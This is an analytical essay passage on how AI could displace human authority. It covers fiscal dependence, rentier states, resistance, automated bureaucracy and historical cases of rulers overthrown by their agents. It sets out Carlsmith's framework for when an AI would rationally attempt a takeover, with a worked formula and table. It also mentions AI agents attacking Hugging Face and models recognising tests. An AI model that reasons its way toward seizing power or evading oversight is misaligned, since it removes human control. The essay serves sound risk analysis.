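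AI could replace the workers, police and officials on whom rulers depend. If AI systems do most of the work, governments will have to tax AI profits instead of wages. Automated police would not refuse an order out of sympathy, and automated surveillance might identify protest organisers before a protest starts. AI could also draft laws and help interpret them, until most citizens could not understand the law without an AI system to explain it.

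A government that no longer needed its people would lose less by ignoring them. Governments could reach that point without anyone planning it, because a country that kept humans in charge of its army and economy might fall behind one that didn't, and companies would face the same pressure from competitors.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, quote a formula that shows how much tax revenue is at stake. It comes from the economists Korinek and Lockwood and gives the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of GDP:

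(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, 1 − α is labour's share, and ε is an elasticity that governs how much taxable work there is. Labour's share in the United States has stayed around 60% for over a century. If ε is 0.5 (an invented value), the maximum is 0.6 / 1.3, or 46% of GDP. If labour's share fell to 10%, the maximum would be 0.1 / 1.05, or just under 10%.

Kulveit and colleagues also explain why the economy, culture and the state might not correct each other. Suppose wages collapse and the government supports everyone from taxes on AI companies. People can still buy food, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Regulating AI-made news and entertainment creates a similar problem, because it gives the government more control over what people believe. AI companies can also spend their new wealth on influencing laws and opinions, as tobacco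 companies did for decades.

In the milder outcome, people remain rich and still vote, but politicians rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them. That would be displacement if the politicians could no longer overrule the systems. In the severe outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford necessities.

Pensioners are a problem for this argument. Most neither work nor serve in the army, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them and rarely dare to cut their pensions, largely because pensioners vote. Formal rights can therefore protect people whom the state does not need. A defender of the argument could answer that votes count only if defeated governments leave office, which they do partly because officials and soldiers would not help them stay. This is a good answer, but it implies that replacing soldiers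 with AI would be much more dangerous than losing income tax.

### The comparison with oil states

In some oil-rich countries, which political scientists call rentier states, the government has relied for decades on revenue that few citizens help to produce. Kulveit and colleagues use these countries to show what happens when a state needs its people less: citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics, and the government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

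Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich countries with free schools and health care for citizens. Venezuela is very poor now, but it was one of the richest countries in Latin America for decades while it lived on oil. Saudi Arabia looks more like a milder outcome, in which people live comfortably but have almost no say in government.

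The evidence on whether oil wealth makes countries less democratic is mixed. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that, among 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, oil exporters were less democratic than otherwise similar countries. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons can mistake other differences between countries for the effect of oil. They followed individual countries over time, some from 1800, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make a country less democratic in the long run. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that foreign companies had kept much of the profit until governments nationalized the oil industry in the 1970s. They found that from about 1980 oil did make dictatorships less likely to become democracies.

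Norway already had strong courts and a strong parliament when it discovered its main oil reserves in 1969, and it stayed a democracy. Kuwait has had an elected parliament for much of the time since 1963, and that parliament often caused ministers serious trouble, though the ruler suspended it in 2024. Taxes do not reliably bring political rights. Saudi Arabia introduced a sales tax in 2018 and tripled it two years later without giving its people a national vote.

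Oil money seems mostly to preserve the kind of government that first receives it. If AI revenue works the same way, its effect will depend largely on how accountable governments are when it arrives. But no oil state has shown what happens when rulers can do without human cooperation altogether. Norway still needs its workers and taxes them heavily, and the shah of Iran depended on the oil workers who went on strike against him. AI could replace workers, clerks and soldiers as well as taxpayers, so the danger may be greater than the history of oil states suggests.

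Irwin and colleagues want to protect public revenue with a tax on tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. The tax would be a percentage of the service's price. The government of the customer's country would collect it, even if the model ran abroad. The companies that own the data centres would count the tokens, though this would miss people who run models on their own machines.

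Such a tax could prevent a budget crisis. Only final customers would pay it, so the government would keep some interest in people having money to spend. But if most of that money came from the government, it would only be taking back part of its own payments.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would accept this without resistance. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that worsens the problem, in a society that never really fights back. He expects conflict between people who lose their jobs or freedom to AI and an opposing bloc of companies and workers who depend on it. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules.

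Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point when expectations about superhuman AI become strong enough to change how, or whether, people develop it. If people believe a prediction that AI will disempower everyone, their response could make it false.

His criticism is slightly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider attempts to correct the problem and argue that many would backfire. The best reply to him is that resistance needs leverage. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines spread anyway. He also cites the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm labourers destroyed threshing machines with more success. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé found in their history of the riots that the machines did not return on the old scale.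 Labour was cheap, so many farmers had gained little from the machines.

In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days and won a contract under which studios cannot force them to use AI. They had leverage because the studios still needed scripts. A social singularity would probably also have to happen while enough people could still withhold something that employers or governments needed. Jedlička concedes that a failed revolt may strengthen the people in power, and that the gradual loss of human influence described by Kulveit's group could continue for a long time before unrest breaks out. He and Kulveit's group therefore disagree largely about timing.

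MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* gives another reason to doubt that people would react in time, which is that a technology people rely on is hard to switch off. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns for an agreement to stop AI development before it becomes too powerful to control.) When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes in his honour. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and people voluntarily dimmed their lights for one minute instead. An AI shutdown would last much longer, and many countries would have to agree that the danger was real. People also quickly come to see the gains from AI as normal. If a hospital uses AI to save 200 patients a week instead of 100, switching it off will look like killing 100 people a week.

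This is good evidence that a shutdown would be hard. But the essay goes too far in calling a quick, large-scale response to a rogue AI "realistically impossible". In spring 2020, most governments responded to Covid-19 by closing schools and much of their economies within weeks, at enormous cost and without a common plan. The Pentagon also ordered its staff to remove a model it valued, and OpenAI cancelled a launch. But Covid was already killing people when governments acted, and they might find it harder to agree about an AI system that had not yet hurt anyone.

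### A bureaucracy without people

Even without resistance, a ruler might find that AI could not run the state alone. In *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) compare language models to markets and bureaucracies. All three simplify huge amounts of information so that millions of people can deal with each other. Every simplification leaves something out, which benefits some people at the expense of others.

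In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into a few broad grades. The owners of grain elevators bought grain of different qualities from farmers and mixed in just enough of the good grain to sell the whole lot at a higher grade. The farmers felt they were being robbed but found it hard to explain how. People whom an AI system treats badly may find it even harder to explain how they were wronged.

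Farrell and Shalizi also reject the idea that bureaucracies fail mainly because officials don't do what leaders want. Officials have to serve several goals that nobody can measure on one scale. A benefits office has to pay people quickly, catch fraud and avoid ruining honest families. No amount of data can show how many wrongly accused families are worth one fraudster caught, so someone has to make a political choice and defend it.

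AI would add problems of its own, since a model trained not to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre might also fail to warn Chinese officials about new unrest. The essay compares this to Mao's famine, when provincial officials exaggerated their harvests, the central government took the crops, and more than 30 million people starved.

In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell argues that a mistaken view of bureaucracy did damage in Washington. If officials exist only to carry out the leader's programme, and AI will soon be able to do that, a government may see little reason to keep them. Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) gave language models many open-ended tasks, often with bad results. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) notes that DOGE proposed using a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations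 while the administration was cutting the federal workforce. If the model had selected the wrong regulations, fewer experienced officials would have been there to notice.

The strongest answer to Farrell and Shalizi is that a ruler may not need the bureaucracy to work well. A government of AI systems might make strange mistakes and serve the public badly, but a ruler could tolerate that if nobody inside it could refuse an order. *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* warns that if AI replaced most officials, future leaders might change what the government does "at the press of a button". Someone would still have to choose between conflicting goals, but a small group could do that, or leave the choice to the AI and accept the results. Farrell and Shalizi make a good case that politics would continue inside an automated state, but they do not show that it would have to involve many people.

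They also call it a category error to see large models as future self-motivated agents. Two months after their essay came out, OpenAI's agents organised their attack on Hugging Face. The agents may not count as self-motivated, since people had set their task, but they acted far more like a group of conspirators than a library or a market.

### Whether capability could make institutions irrelevant

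A much more capable AI system might not need rulers to depend on it or officials to hand it their work. It could bypass human institutions if it controlled enough robots, factories and power plants to keep running without human help. It would then not need anyone to obey it, though it might not try to govern anyone either.

A less powerful system could cause the breakdowns itself. Three people ran Egypt for weeks by forging decrees in a dead sultan's name, and an AI system that could imitate any minister could start a command crisis at any time. It might also empty the treasury's accounts or blackmail generals. Jedlička suggests in a footnote that a superintelligent system might be able to predict and trigger social upheavals.

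MIRI's essay argues that no attack would be necessary, because people will already have given the most capable system control of the economy. In its example, two investment firms have equally good AI. One firm studies every trade the AI recommends, while the other follows it blindly and trades much faster. If the AI is better than any human trader, the second firm will make far more money. But real firms also have to worry about errors. In 2012 faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes. Competing firms gain most from delegating decisions to AI when the systems are reliable or when somebody else pays for the mistakes.

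The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a way to work out when capability would be enough. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* he asks when trying to take over would be a rational choice for an AI system. The system must be able to make plans and carry them out, and a takeover must be among the plans it considers. It must also care about results far enough in the future for the power to be useful. Even then, it has to prefer its best takeover plan to its best alternative. That depends on five things:

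- how satisfied it is with the best alternative (S)
- how much it would value the situation after a successful takeover (A, for ambition)
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing (I, for inhibition)
- its chance of success (p)
- how it values a failed attempt (F)

In simplified form, the system attempts a takeover if

p(A − I) + (1 − p)F > S

The table shows the left-hand side of the formula for the invented values A = 100, S = 60 and F = −50.

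| Chance of success | Every path requires acts it dislikes (I = 30) | At least one path avoids them (I = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −14 | −5 |
| 90% | 58 | 85 |

If a takeover has a 30% chance of success, the system does better to keep working as normal, whether or not it objects to the path. If the chance is 90%, it attempts a takeover only if it can find a path it doesn't object to, because a takeover by a path it objects to has a value of 58, less than the 60 for working as normal. So both the ease of takeover and the number of paths matter.

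Institutions affect almost every term. Armed forces that can operate without the network lower an AI system's chance of success. Limits on what the system can reach close off paths to success, and the ability to catch and retrain it may make failure worse from its point of view. Carlsmith calls these measures option control and distinguishes them from motivation control, which shapes what the system wants. Societies reduce crime in both ways, by making theft difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong.

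The older case for AI risk, which Carlsmith associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, concerns a system so powerful that it could take over very easily and in many ways. It would be unlikely to fail, and it could probably find a way that avoids its inhibitions, so even a slight preference for power could be enough to make it take over. In one of Bostrom's examples, a system that only has to make one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Such a small benefit could motivate a takeover only if the system had almost nothing to lose by attempting it.

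If a system like that existed, the condition of courts, treasuries and armies would hardly matter. Carlsmith thinks people may well be able to avoid creating one. He is less hopeful about avoiding "global vulnerability", where people keep their power only because AI systems choose not to seek it or because people actively restrict what those systems can do. Institutions would matter a great deal in that situation. Several AI systems with different goals would also have to share the gains from a joint takeover, which would make it less attractive to each.

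The framework covers only systems that choose to take over, whereas in the gradual story no AI system has to want power at all.

### Weak states and insecure dictators

Some people accept that dependence on AI could weaken institutions but think many were already weak. If so, officials may rely on AI sooner, and fewer people will be able to correct its mistakes. In an international survey of adult skills, the share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that the US government rarely did what ordinary citizens wanted when they disagreed with rich people or organised interests. Later researchers noted that rich and middle-income Americans wanted the same thing on about 90% of these questions, and that the rich won only 53% of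 the rest.

If Gilens and Page are right, the US government could ignore its citizens throughout those years even though it needed their work and taxes. That need would then have protected citizens less than Kulveit and colleagues assume, and citizens would have less to lose when it disappears. But the need may still have prevented much worse treatment than losing a policy dispute.

Dictators might have the most to gain from replacing people with AI. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems, if rulers can control them, do not take bribes or build their own followings as human officials do. *Algorithmic A-Legality* argues, however, that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. These states rule by threatening punishment and rewarding loyalty, but an AI agent can't be imprisoned and only imitates loyalty. It can also move across borders, which makes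 a strong secret police less useful against it. People who lose their jobs to AI may also turn against the regime.

Some of this argument is too strong. A ruler who can't jail an AI system may be able to delete or retrain it, and OpenAI shut down its agents in July. Rulers also don't need real devotion if imitation produces the same behaviour. The Ayyubid sultans could not know whether their slave-soldiers were devoted to them, but got decades of service from them. But a dictator who replaced unreliable conscripts with an AI system he could not verify might be making a similar mistake to the sultans', and he would also have got rid of the people who could have defended him against it.

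### Factual disagreements

Several disagreements about facts divide these positions, and evidence could narrow most of them.

- **How many people an automated state needs.** Kulveit's group expects AI to outperform people in almost every role, while Farrell and Shalizi expect constant disputes that a machine cannot settle. Governments could count how many staff an automated office still employs after five years, and how many it has had to rehire.
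- **Whether rights survive once rulers no longer need the people who hold them.** Norway suggests that they can, at least where democracy came first, though its government still needs its people. A better test would be a democracy that got most of its revenue from AI companies and had automated much of its police force.
- **When resistance would come.** Jedlička's objection is strongest if people organise while strikes still hurt. If AI spreads through a workplace faster than a union can negotiate, it is much weaker.
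- **Whether advanced AI systems will do what their owners want.** If they do, rulers may escape their dependence on other people and keep power for themselves or use it to seize more. If they don't, replacing people could cost the rulers their own authority.
- **How easy a takeover would be, and by how many paths.** Carlsmith's framework shows why this matters but does not supply the answer. Tests in which AI systems try to get past realistic defences would help, although a system might hide what it can do.

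## What the cases share, and which combinations were enough

Most of those disagreements will stay open until a government automates far more of its work than any has so far. Past cases can still show that a particular breakdown wasn't necessary for displacement, or that a combination of breakdowns wasn't enough.

The table describes each case around the time its rulers lost or secured their authority. China has two rows because the Tang emperor lost to his eunuchs in 835 and the Ming emperor got rid of Wei Zhongxian in 1627. The table also includes Germany in 1920, where the government survived even though its army refused to defend it.

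| Case | Elite dependence | Unchecked delegation | Loss of coercive monopoly | Fiscal breakdown | Command crisis | Loss of fallback | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1789 | Present | Absent | Present | Present | Present | Partial | Human rivals took over |
| Iran, 1979 | Partial | Absent | Present | Present | Present | Partial | Human rivals took over |
| Soviet Union, 1991 | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Collapse; human rivals took over |
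| Somalia, 1991 | Present | Absent | Present | Present | Present | Present | Collapse |
| Egypt, 1250 | Present | Partial | Present | Absent | Present | Partial | Agents took over |
| Tang China, 835 | Present | Present | Present | Partial | Absent | Partial | Agents took over |
| Ming China, 1627 | Partial | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Authority restored |
| Bengal, 1757–1772 | Present | Present | Present | Present | Partial | Present | Agents took over |
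| Germany, 1920 | Present | Absent | Present | Absent | Partial | Absent | Authority kept |
| Australia and the Netherlands, 2010s | Absent | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Authority kept |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Absent | Partial | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent | Authority kept |
| US military, 2026 | Partial | Unclear | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Authority kept |

### Disputed entries

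The rating for Iran's elite dependence is a compromise. A strict reader might rate it "absent" because no group could veto the shah's taxes, but someone who counts the oil workers and the air force's technicians would rate it "present".

The Soviet entry for fallback depends on treating the Communist Party as the alternative that Gorbachev had lost. Russia's own government worked well enough, but his rival controlled it. In Bengal, nobody disputed who the nawab was by the time the East India Company took over the revenue in 1765. Two men had claimed the title in 1763, which looks like a full command crisis, but the Company itself had caused most of the earlier disputes.

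The Tang court had lost the taxes of some northern provinces after the rebellion of the 750s but still collected revenue from the south. It could also have fallen back on provincial armies to fight the eunuchs, but a court that invited one in might not be able to send it home, as happened after 903. For the US military, too little is public about how commanders check the work they give to AI.

Each row also depends on the date chosen. A row for Egypt in 1245 would show little besides elite dependence, and a Ming row for 1644 would look much worse than the one for 1627.

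### What the displacements had in common

Six rows describe displacements: France, Iran, the Soviet Union, Egypt, Tang China and Bengal. Siad Barre also lost his authority, but nobody took over making binding decisions for Somalia, so his case counts only as a collapse.

All six displaced rulers had lost their coercive monopoly, and all had at least partial elite dependence and loss of fallback. Each of the other three breakdowns was absent in at least one case. Turanshah still had money when the Mamluks killed him. In France and Iran, no administrator had quietly taken over the ruler's decisions. Nobody disputed Wenzong's right to the Tang throne, even while the eunuchs controlled him.

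Elite dependence alone wasn't enough, since al-Salih relied on his Mamluk commanders for about ten years and kept his authority. Elite dependence together with a disobedient army wasn't enough either, since Germany had both in 1920 and Kapp's putsch still failed. All three breakdowns together come closest to a sufficient combination in the table, because every ruler who had all three, at least in part, lost authority.

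The result is weaker than it looks. It is partly true by definition, since a ruler with no army and no alternative to his agents could hardly take power back. Hindsight also affects the entries. If Chongzhen had failed to remove Wei, historians might have described the officials who helped him as too frightened to be a fallback.

The order of events suggests that dependence and the loss of a fallback can give some warning, while an army's refusal may come too late to be much use as a sign. In Bengal, the nawab lost the French as an alternative three months before Plassey. In Egypt, elite dependence had been visible for a decade, but the guard regiments failed their sultan on the day he died.

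Displacement may not always require the army to disobey first. Stephan and Chenoweth found that many nonviolent campaigns have won without large-scale defections. Hitler took office in January 1933 with the army undivided, and its soldiers swore a personal oath to him only in August 1934, after the president had died. He gained his monopoly on force through his office, whereas the Mamluks were already armed and came to office because of it.

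None of the cases involved a state that completely lost its fallback while its army still obeyed. A government that handed its administration to AI systems and dismissed its clerks, but kept loyal human soldiers, might be in that position. The cases give no direct evidence about what would happen to it.

### How the combinations differ by route

In the four takeovers by force (France, Iran, the Soviet Union and Egypt), the coercive monopoly failed during a full command crisis. These two breakdowns probably reinforce each other. Soldiers are more willing to disobey one authority when another claims their obedience, and a rival's claim is more convincing once soldiers have begun to disobey. Kapp had disobedient soldiers on his side, but few people took his claim to authority seriously.

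Tang China is the only clear example of servants taking over a ruler's decisions while he kept his title. Its eunuchs controlled both the paperwork and the main army near the capital. Wei had much of the same influence over paperwork but no army of his own, and he lost that influence once a new emperor turned against him.

The supplier's takeover in Bengal involved control of the army as well as elite dependence, fiscal breakdown and loss of fallback. The Pentagon in 2026 had only partial elite dependence.

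Bengal and Tang China are single cases, so their combinations of breakdowns don't establish what a route requires. Still, in all three cases where agents took over, they already commanded troops as part of their work for the ruler.

Each type of breakdown also occurred in at least one case that did not end in collapse. Only the Soviet Union and Somalia, which did collapse, combined a full command crisis with a complete loss of fallback. It makes sense that this combination was so damaging, because officials had no agreed superior and no organisation that could carry on without one. In France it was just as unsettled who ruled, but ministries and local officials still did some of their work. This pattern rests on two cases, and only Somalia would remain if a stricter reading found that the Soviet loss of fallback was incomplete.

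### Revolutions that failed

Other researchers have made similar comparisons with more cases. Foran (1997), in *The future of revolutions at the fin-de-siècle*, argues that five conditions have to combine for a social revolution to succeed in the Third World:

- economic growth that leaves many people worse off, through inflation, debt or inequality
- a repressive state built around one ruler, which shuts out even the middle and upper classes
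- shared ideas of resistance that can unite different groups
- an economic downturn
- an "opening" abroad, when the dominant foreign power relaxes its control.

He found all five in Mexico, Cuba, Nicaragua and Iran, and at least one missing wherever a revolution failed, was reversed, stopped at a change of government or never began. His later book compares 10 successes with 29 other cases, according to Peceny's review of it, *Taking Power* (2007).

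Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq, which survived in 1991, is a useful addition to the few survivors in the table. A coalition led by the United States had defeated most of his army, the economy was under blockade, and rebels had risen in the north and south. Foran attributes Hussein's survival to the rebels' failure to coordinate or agree on goals, and to the American decision to stand aside while the rest of the army crushed them. Although Hussein had lost many of his soldiers, enough of the others still obeyed him to put down the revolt.

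Foran's foreign opening has no counterpart among the six breakdowns, which all concern a ruler's own institutions. This may be a real omission, since Western donors had kept Siad Barre's government going, and the shah, at least, believed that Washington's wishes mattered a great deal. But Foran defines an opening loosely enough to include mixed messages from a foreign power or a divided foreign policy, and a historian who already knows that a revolution succeeded can usually find one of those.

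### Forecasting instability

Statistical studies avoid some of this hindsight because they fix their definitions first and apply them to every country. The best known, *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010), covers all countries with more than 500,000 people from 1955 to 2003. Its definition of instability includes civil wars, mass killings of a communal or political group, and "adverse regime changes" such as a coup against a democracy, a radical revolution or the collapse of central authority. Its 141 episodes include Iran from 1977, Somalia from 1988 and the Soviet Union in 1991.

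Goldstone and his co-authors had usable data for 117 episodes. For each, they chose three countries in the same region that had stayed stable around that time, and compared all four as they had been two years before the trouble began. Just four variables were enough to separate the two groups with over 80% accuracy:

- the type of regime
- infant mortality, compared with the world average
- whether at least four neighbouring countries had major armed conflicts
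- whether the state discriminated severely against a minority.

Regime type mattered most, and the most dangerous type was a partial democracy with factionalism, where leaders compete for office but split into hostile blocs that refuse to compromise. Its odds of instability were over 30 times those of a full autocracy, other things being equal. The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the measure of factionalism already counts some political violence, so the finding might be circular. When Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of protest and violence to the model, the effect of regime type hardly changed.

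They then tested the model on 1995 to 2004, using only data that a forecaster would have had before each year. Of the 21 outbreaks in that decade, 18 came in countries the model had ranked in the riskiest fifth two years earlier. It also ranked countries in that fifth 233 times when no outbreak followed, so only 18 of its 251 warnings, or about 7%, were right. When the model gave no warning, an outbreak followed about 0.3% of the time, so it separated dangerous situations from safe ones very well. Predicting stability everywhere would have been right 98% of the time but would have missed every outbreak.

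These results give some support to the idea that divisions among elites are dangerous, but less to the idea that fiscal breakdown is. Public debt, inflation and recession added nothing significant to the model. This is some evidence against the debt term in Goldstone's own stress indicator, at least for short-range forecasts in recent decades, though debt is only a rough measure of fiscal breakdown.

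The model has also become less accurate over time. In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) tested it over different periods and found that its accuracy peaked in 1995–2004, the decade the original study had used as its test, and that it performed relatively poorly afterwards. The Arab uprisings of 2011, which broke out in autocracies, were only part of the reason. Models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict had similar trouble. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time and that a successful forecast is weak evidence for the theory behind it.

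If four variables that had worked for decades could lose much of their accuracy within a few years, we should be at least as cautious about six breakdowns drawn from cases as old as 835. Instability also differs from displacement. A government can stay in office through years of civil war, and the data may record a country as stable even when its emperor signs whatever his eunuchs give him.

### How dictators lose office

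Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, looks at individual rulers. Between 1946 and 2008, 316 dictators lost power by unconstitutional means, which leaves out natural deaths, elections and regular successions. Svolik could establish what had happened to 303 of them:

| How they lost power | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
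| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

More than two-thirds of the dictators who fell were removed by members of their inner circle, government or security forces, the people they needed to rule. This fits the finding that elite dependence appears in every displacement. But the figures cover only dictators who fell, so they don't show how many others depended on the same kinds of people and died in office. Many of these removals replaced the leader but changed little else. Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, for example, and the Communist Party went on ruling the Soviet Union.

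A dictator can sometimes end this dependence. In Svolik's account, a dictator's allies can only really protect themselves by threatening to overthrow him, because no court can hold him to a bargain. If he gets away with several small grabs for power, they may become too weak to carry out the threat. Such rulers tend to leave office in other ways rather than being overthrown by their allies. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein, and Muammar Qaddafi fell to an uprising.

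Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, agree that coups have long been the greatest threat to dictators but find that popular protest is becoming a more common way for their regimes to fall. They suggest that the share of coups fell partly because Western powers changed their priorities after the Cold War. An essay published by History News Network argues that revolutions which depend on crowds, without a deeper breakdown of the state, are moderately successful at best and may turn into civil wars. If so, a crowd may be enough to remove a ruler without being enough to put a secure successor in his place.

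### Why several breakdowns can come together

If the breakdowns were independent, needing several at once would make displacement less likely than any one of them. For example, if four breakdowns each had a 10% chance of happening in a given decade, the chance of all four happening in that decade would be 0.1⁴ = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

The breakdowns are unlikely to be independent. Gleditsch, Olar and Radean argue in *Going, going, gone?* that protests threaten leaders partly by making members of the ruling coalition more likely to defect. A war or a ruler's death can likewise damage several of a regime's supports at once.

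Suppose, then, that a general crisis has a 5% chance of occurring in the decade and raises the chance of each breakdown to 60%. To keep each one's overall average at 10%, its chance without a crisis has to be about 7.4%. If the breakdowns are otherwise independent, the chance of all four is

0.05 × 0.6⁴ + 0.95 × 0.074⁴ ≈ 0.0065

The probability is now roughly one in 154, about 65 times higher than before, although no single breakdown has become more likely. Almost all of that probability comes from the crisis.

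| | Independent breakdowns | Breakdowns linked by a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of each one | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of none | 66% | 70% |
| Chance of all four | 0.01% | 0.65% |

The country with linked breakdowns also has more decades in which nothing goes wrong. Its record could therefore look slightly better than its neighbour's, even though the country is much more likely to have all its institutions break down at once.

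One breakdown can also cause another, as when the French treasury's failure led to an elected assembly that soldiers could support against the king. If the first of four breakdowns has a 10% chance of occurring, and each then has a 50% chance of causing the next, the probability of all four is 0.1 × 0.5³ = 0.0125. All these numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real probabilities for any government. The result depends heavily on how likely each breakdown is to cause the next.

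AI could strengthen the links if the tax office, the police and the army all relied on one model or one data centre. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) found in a small theoretical model that certain emergency powers were safe to give AI agents one at a time but unsafe to give together.

### The limits of historical analogy

With only 12 rows in the table, a single new case could overturn most of its patterns. For example, a state that recovered after losing its army, its elite and its fallback would refute the claim that losing all three is enough.

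The cases are also hand-picked. Half the rows end in displacement, whereas Goldstone and colleagues found that instability of any kind began in only about 2% of the years they observed. Historians write much more about the servants who overthrew their masters than about the thousands whose masters quietly dismissed them. A fairer sample would probably include many more rulers who depended on agents they couldn't fully check and came to no harm, and it might also include some who lost control without anyone recording it.

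The hardest limit to get around is that every agent in the past cases was human. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) offers Chile's 1973 military coup as a precedent for a sudden AI takeover. President Salvador Allende's coalition had won 44% of the vote in congressional elections six months earlier, but he could do little once the armed forces turned on him. Chin acknowledges that people carried out the whole coup, and thinks an AI agent could conceivably organise one remotely. The coup is good evidence that a government with wide support can lose its army quickly, but it isn't evidence of whether officers would follow a machine.

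Chin uses the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as a precedent for a gradual loss of control. Automated trading helped to wipe almost $1 trillion off US share values before prices recovered, all in less than half an hour. Machines caused much of the trouble, and the trading firms had come to rely on them over several years. But nobody lost the authority to run the markets, so the crash is a precedent for an accident in an automated system and hardly one for the displacement of human authority.

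It is hard to say whether AI systems would be easier or harder to control than human agents. The Mamluks and the Company's employees wanted things that other people could bargain over, and AI systems might not. But a developer can at least try to test a copy of a model in a thousand invented crises before deploying it, or to retrain every copy overnight, which no sultan could do with his commanders and regiments. The model may, however, recognise that it is being tested.

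AI systems could also differ from human armies in how they coordinate. Armies usually split slowly enough for a ruler to win some soldiers back, whereas copies of one model might all change sides at once, or none might.

The entries about people are easier to apply to AI. Today's soldiers, clerks and budgets matter much more than an AI system's goals in determining whether an army would obey an order to shut down a data centre, or whether a ministry could pay pensions without its software.
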